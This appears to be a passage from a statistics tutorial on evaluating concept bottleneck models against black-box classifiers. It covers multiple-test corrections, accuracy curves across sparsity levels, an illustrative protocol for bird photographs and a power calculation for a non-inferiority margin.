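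The interval would be stronger evidence if the researchers had set the margin beforehand, and it assumes that the 200 pairs of datasets are independent, but it is still much better evidence than the p-value. A significant p-value also doesn't show that a difference is large enough to matter. In the paper's comparison between opposing and independent concepts, black-box accuracy was typically 0.5 points higher with opposing concepts, which is a significant difference (p = 0.023) but hardly matters in practice.

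### Many models, measures and sparsity levels

Comparing three models pairwise on four measures at six levels of sparsity takes 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 tests. If there were no real differences, about 3.6 of these tests would still be significant at the 0.05 level on average.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false claim to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first passes and the second fails, so the third doesn't count as significant either, although it is below 0.05.

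The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of claims made that are false. Its thresholds for the same three p-values are 0.0167, 0.033 and 0.05, and all three pass. The method suits a broad search in which a few false leads do little harm. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* uses it with the corrected t-test.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct as a group. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) applies Holm's method to six pairwise comparisons of image encoders, separately for each task and measure. The 5% limit then holds within each group of six but not for the paper as a whole.

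Correcting for multiple tests can make it impossible for a small experiment to reach significance. With ten folds, the smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test can give is 0.002, while Holm's first threshold for 72 tests is 0.0007, so no result could pass. The two p-values of 0.0488 would also fail, because with two tests the smaller one has to be below 0.025. But no correction is needed if the claim is that frustration falls on both tasks, since both tests then have to pass. Choosing one main comparison beforehand avoids most of these problems, and the other results can be reported as exploratory, with their intervals.

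### Curves instead of single points

A CBM's accuracy depends on how many concepts it may use, so a comparison at one level of sparsity can mislead. De Santis and colleagues report accuracy at an NCC of 5 and the average over six levels from 5 to 30. The mean accuracy over the other five levels can be calculated from these two figures, though the paper doesn't do so. The table shows the results for the 200 bird species in CUB, where the black box gets 76.67%.

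| Model | NCC of 5 | Mean for NCC of 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 58.08% | 73.69% |
| VLG-CBM, checking every concept in every photograph | 69.12% | 72.88% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 74.28% |

At an NCC of 5, VLG-CBM leads LF-CBM by 11 points, but at the higher levels it is 0.8 points behind. That difference could be noise, since neither model has results from several seeds, but the 11-point lead has clearly gone. M-CBM's lead over LF-CBM shrinks from 15.6 points to 0.6. A paper that reported only one column could make the choice of model look crucial or unimportant, depending on the column.

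Plotting accuracy against NCC avoids this. The plot should also include the black box's accuracy as a horizontal line and a curve for random concept names. Without that curve, a reader might take LF-CBM's rise to nearly 74% as evidence for its concepts, although leakage could explain much of the rise at those levels.

Every curve has to use the same definition of sparsity. Rao and colleagues count the concepts needed to reach 90% of a class's score, while De Santis and colleagues count those that make up 95% of the total contribution, so the same model can get different counts.

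If a researcher tests the whole curve, each bootstrap resample should use the same photographs at every level, because errors at neighbouring levels are closely related. A simpler plan is to choose one level for the main test, based on how many concepts a user will read, and only describe the rest of the curve.

### A complete protocol

The following illustrative plan applies these choices to the 887 photographs of gulls and terns. Parisini and colleagues did not use it.

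| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does training a CBM with three named concepts give accuracy within 2 points of training a black box, for new photographs of the same species? |
| Models | Black box, CBM, and SAE with a linear readout on its best latents |
| Controls | Majority-class rate, linear probe, multitask black box, CBM without a concept loss, CBM with shuffled concept annotations, untrained SAE |
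| Matched | CLIP activations, hidden-layer width in the black box and CBM, number of tuning trials, rule for stopping training; differences in annotation reported |
| Splits | 20 saved splits at 75:25, stratified by class, with near-duplicate photographs kept together; scaling, tuning, SAE training and latent selection repeated inside each training set |
| Initialisations | Three new ones per model and split, with the scores averaged; rule for failed runs written down first |
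| Main measure | CBM accuracy minus black-box accuracy |
| Other measures | Concept accuracy and precision, accuracy averaged over the two classes, SAE accuracy with 1, 3, 10 and 30 latents |
| Margin | 2 points, with a written reason |
| Analysis | 95% interval from the corrected t-test; non-inferior if the lower limit is above −2; Holm's method for other formal claims; every split's result published |

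The SAE readout with three latents most closely matches the CBM's three concept scores. The CBM with shuffled annotations shows how accurate the concept layer can be when its names mean nothing.

Before starting the main experiment, the researcher should check whether it could answer the question. Suppose a short pilot suggests that the difference between the CBM and the black box, averaged over three initialisations, has a standard deviation of 5 points across splits. The corrected standard error for 20 splits is then

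5 × √(1/20 + 1/3) = 3.1 points

With 20 splits, the 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors to each side, or about 6.5 points. If the two models had the same average accuracy, the lower limit would be −6.5, far below −2. The CBM would pass only if it beat the black box by more than 4.5 points in the experiment. More splits could lower the standard error only to 2.9 points, so the researcher can't usefully test a 2-point margin on this dataset.

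The researcher could collect more data. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the models are equal, the margin has to be about 2.95 standard errors, so the standard error has to fall to 0.68 points. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of photographs, that takes about 21 times as many, or roughly 18,600, which is more than the whole CUB collection. Training more initialisations per split is easier than collecting photographs, and is worth trying first if the pilot shows that much of the variation comes from training.

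Another option is to widen the margin, but it would have to be about 9 points to give the same 80% chance with the existing photographs. A margin that wide might be acceptable when a readable model is only used to explore a dataset, but it would be hard to defend in a hospital.

Or the researcher could make a weaker claim. If the CBM averaged one point below the black box, the researcher could report that the data are compatible with the CBM being anywhere from 7.5 points worse to 5.5 points better. The researcher could also limit the claim to two finished models instead of the two training methods. If exactly one of those models is right on 11% of photographs, testing a 2-point margin requires about 2,200 new test photographs, far fewer than 18,600. The researcher has to choose among these options before the main runs, because someone who has seen the result can always find a margin that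 the CBM passes.
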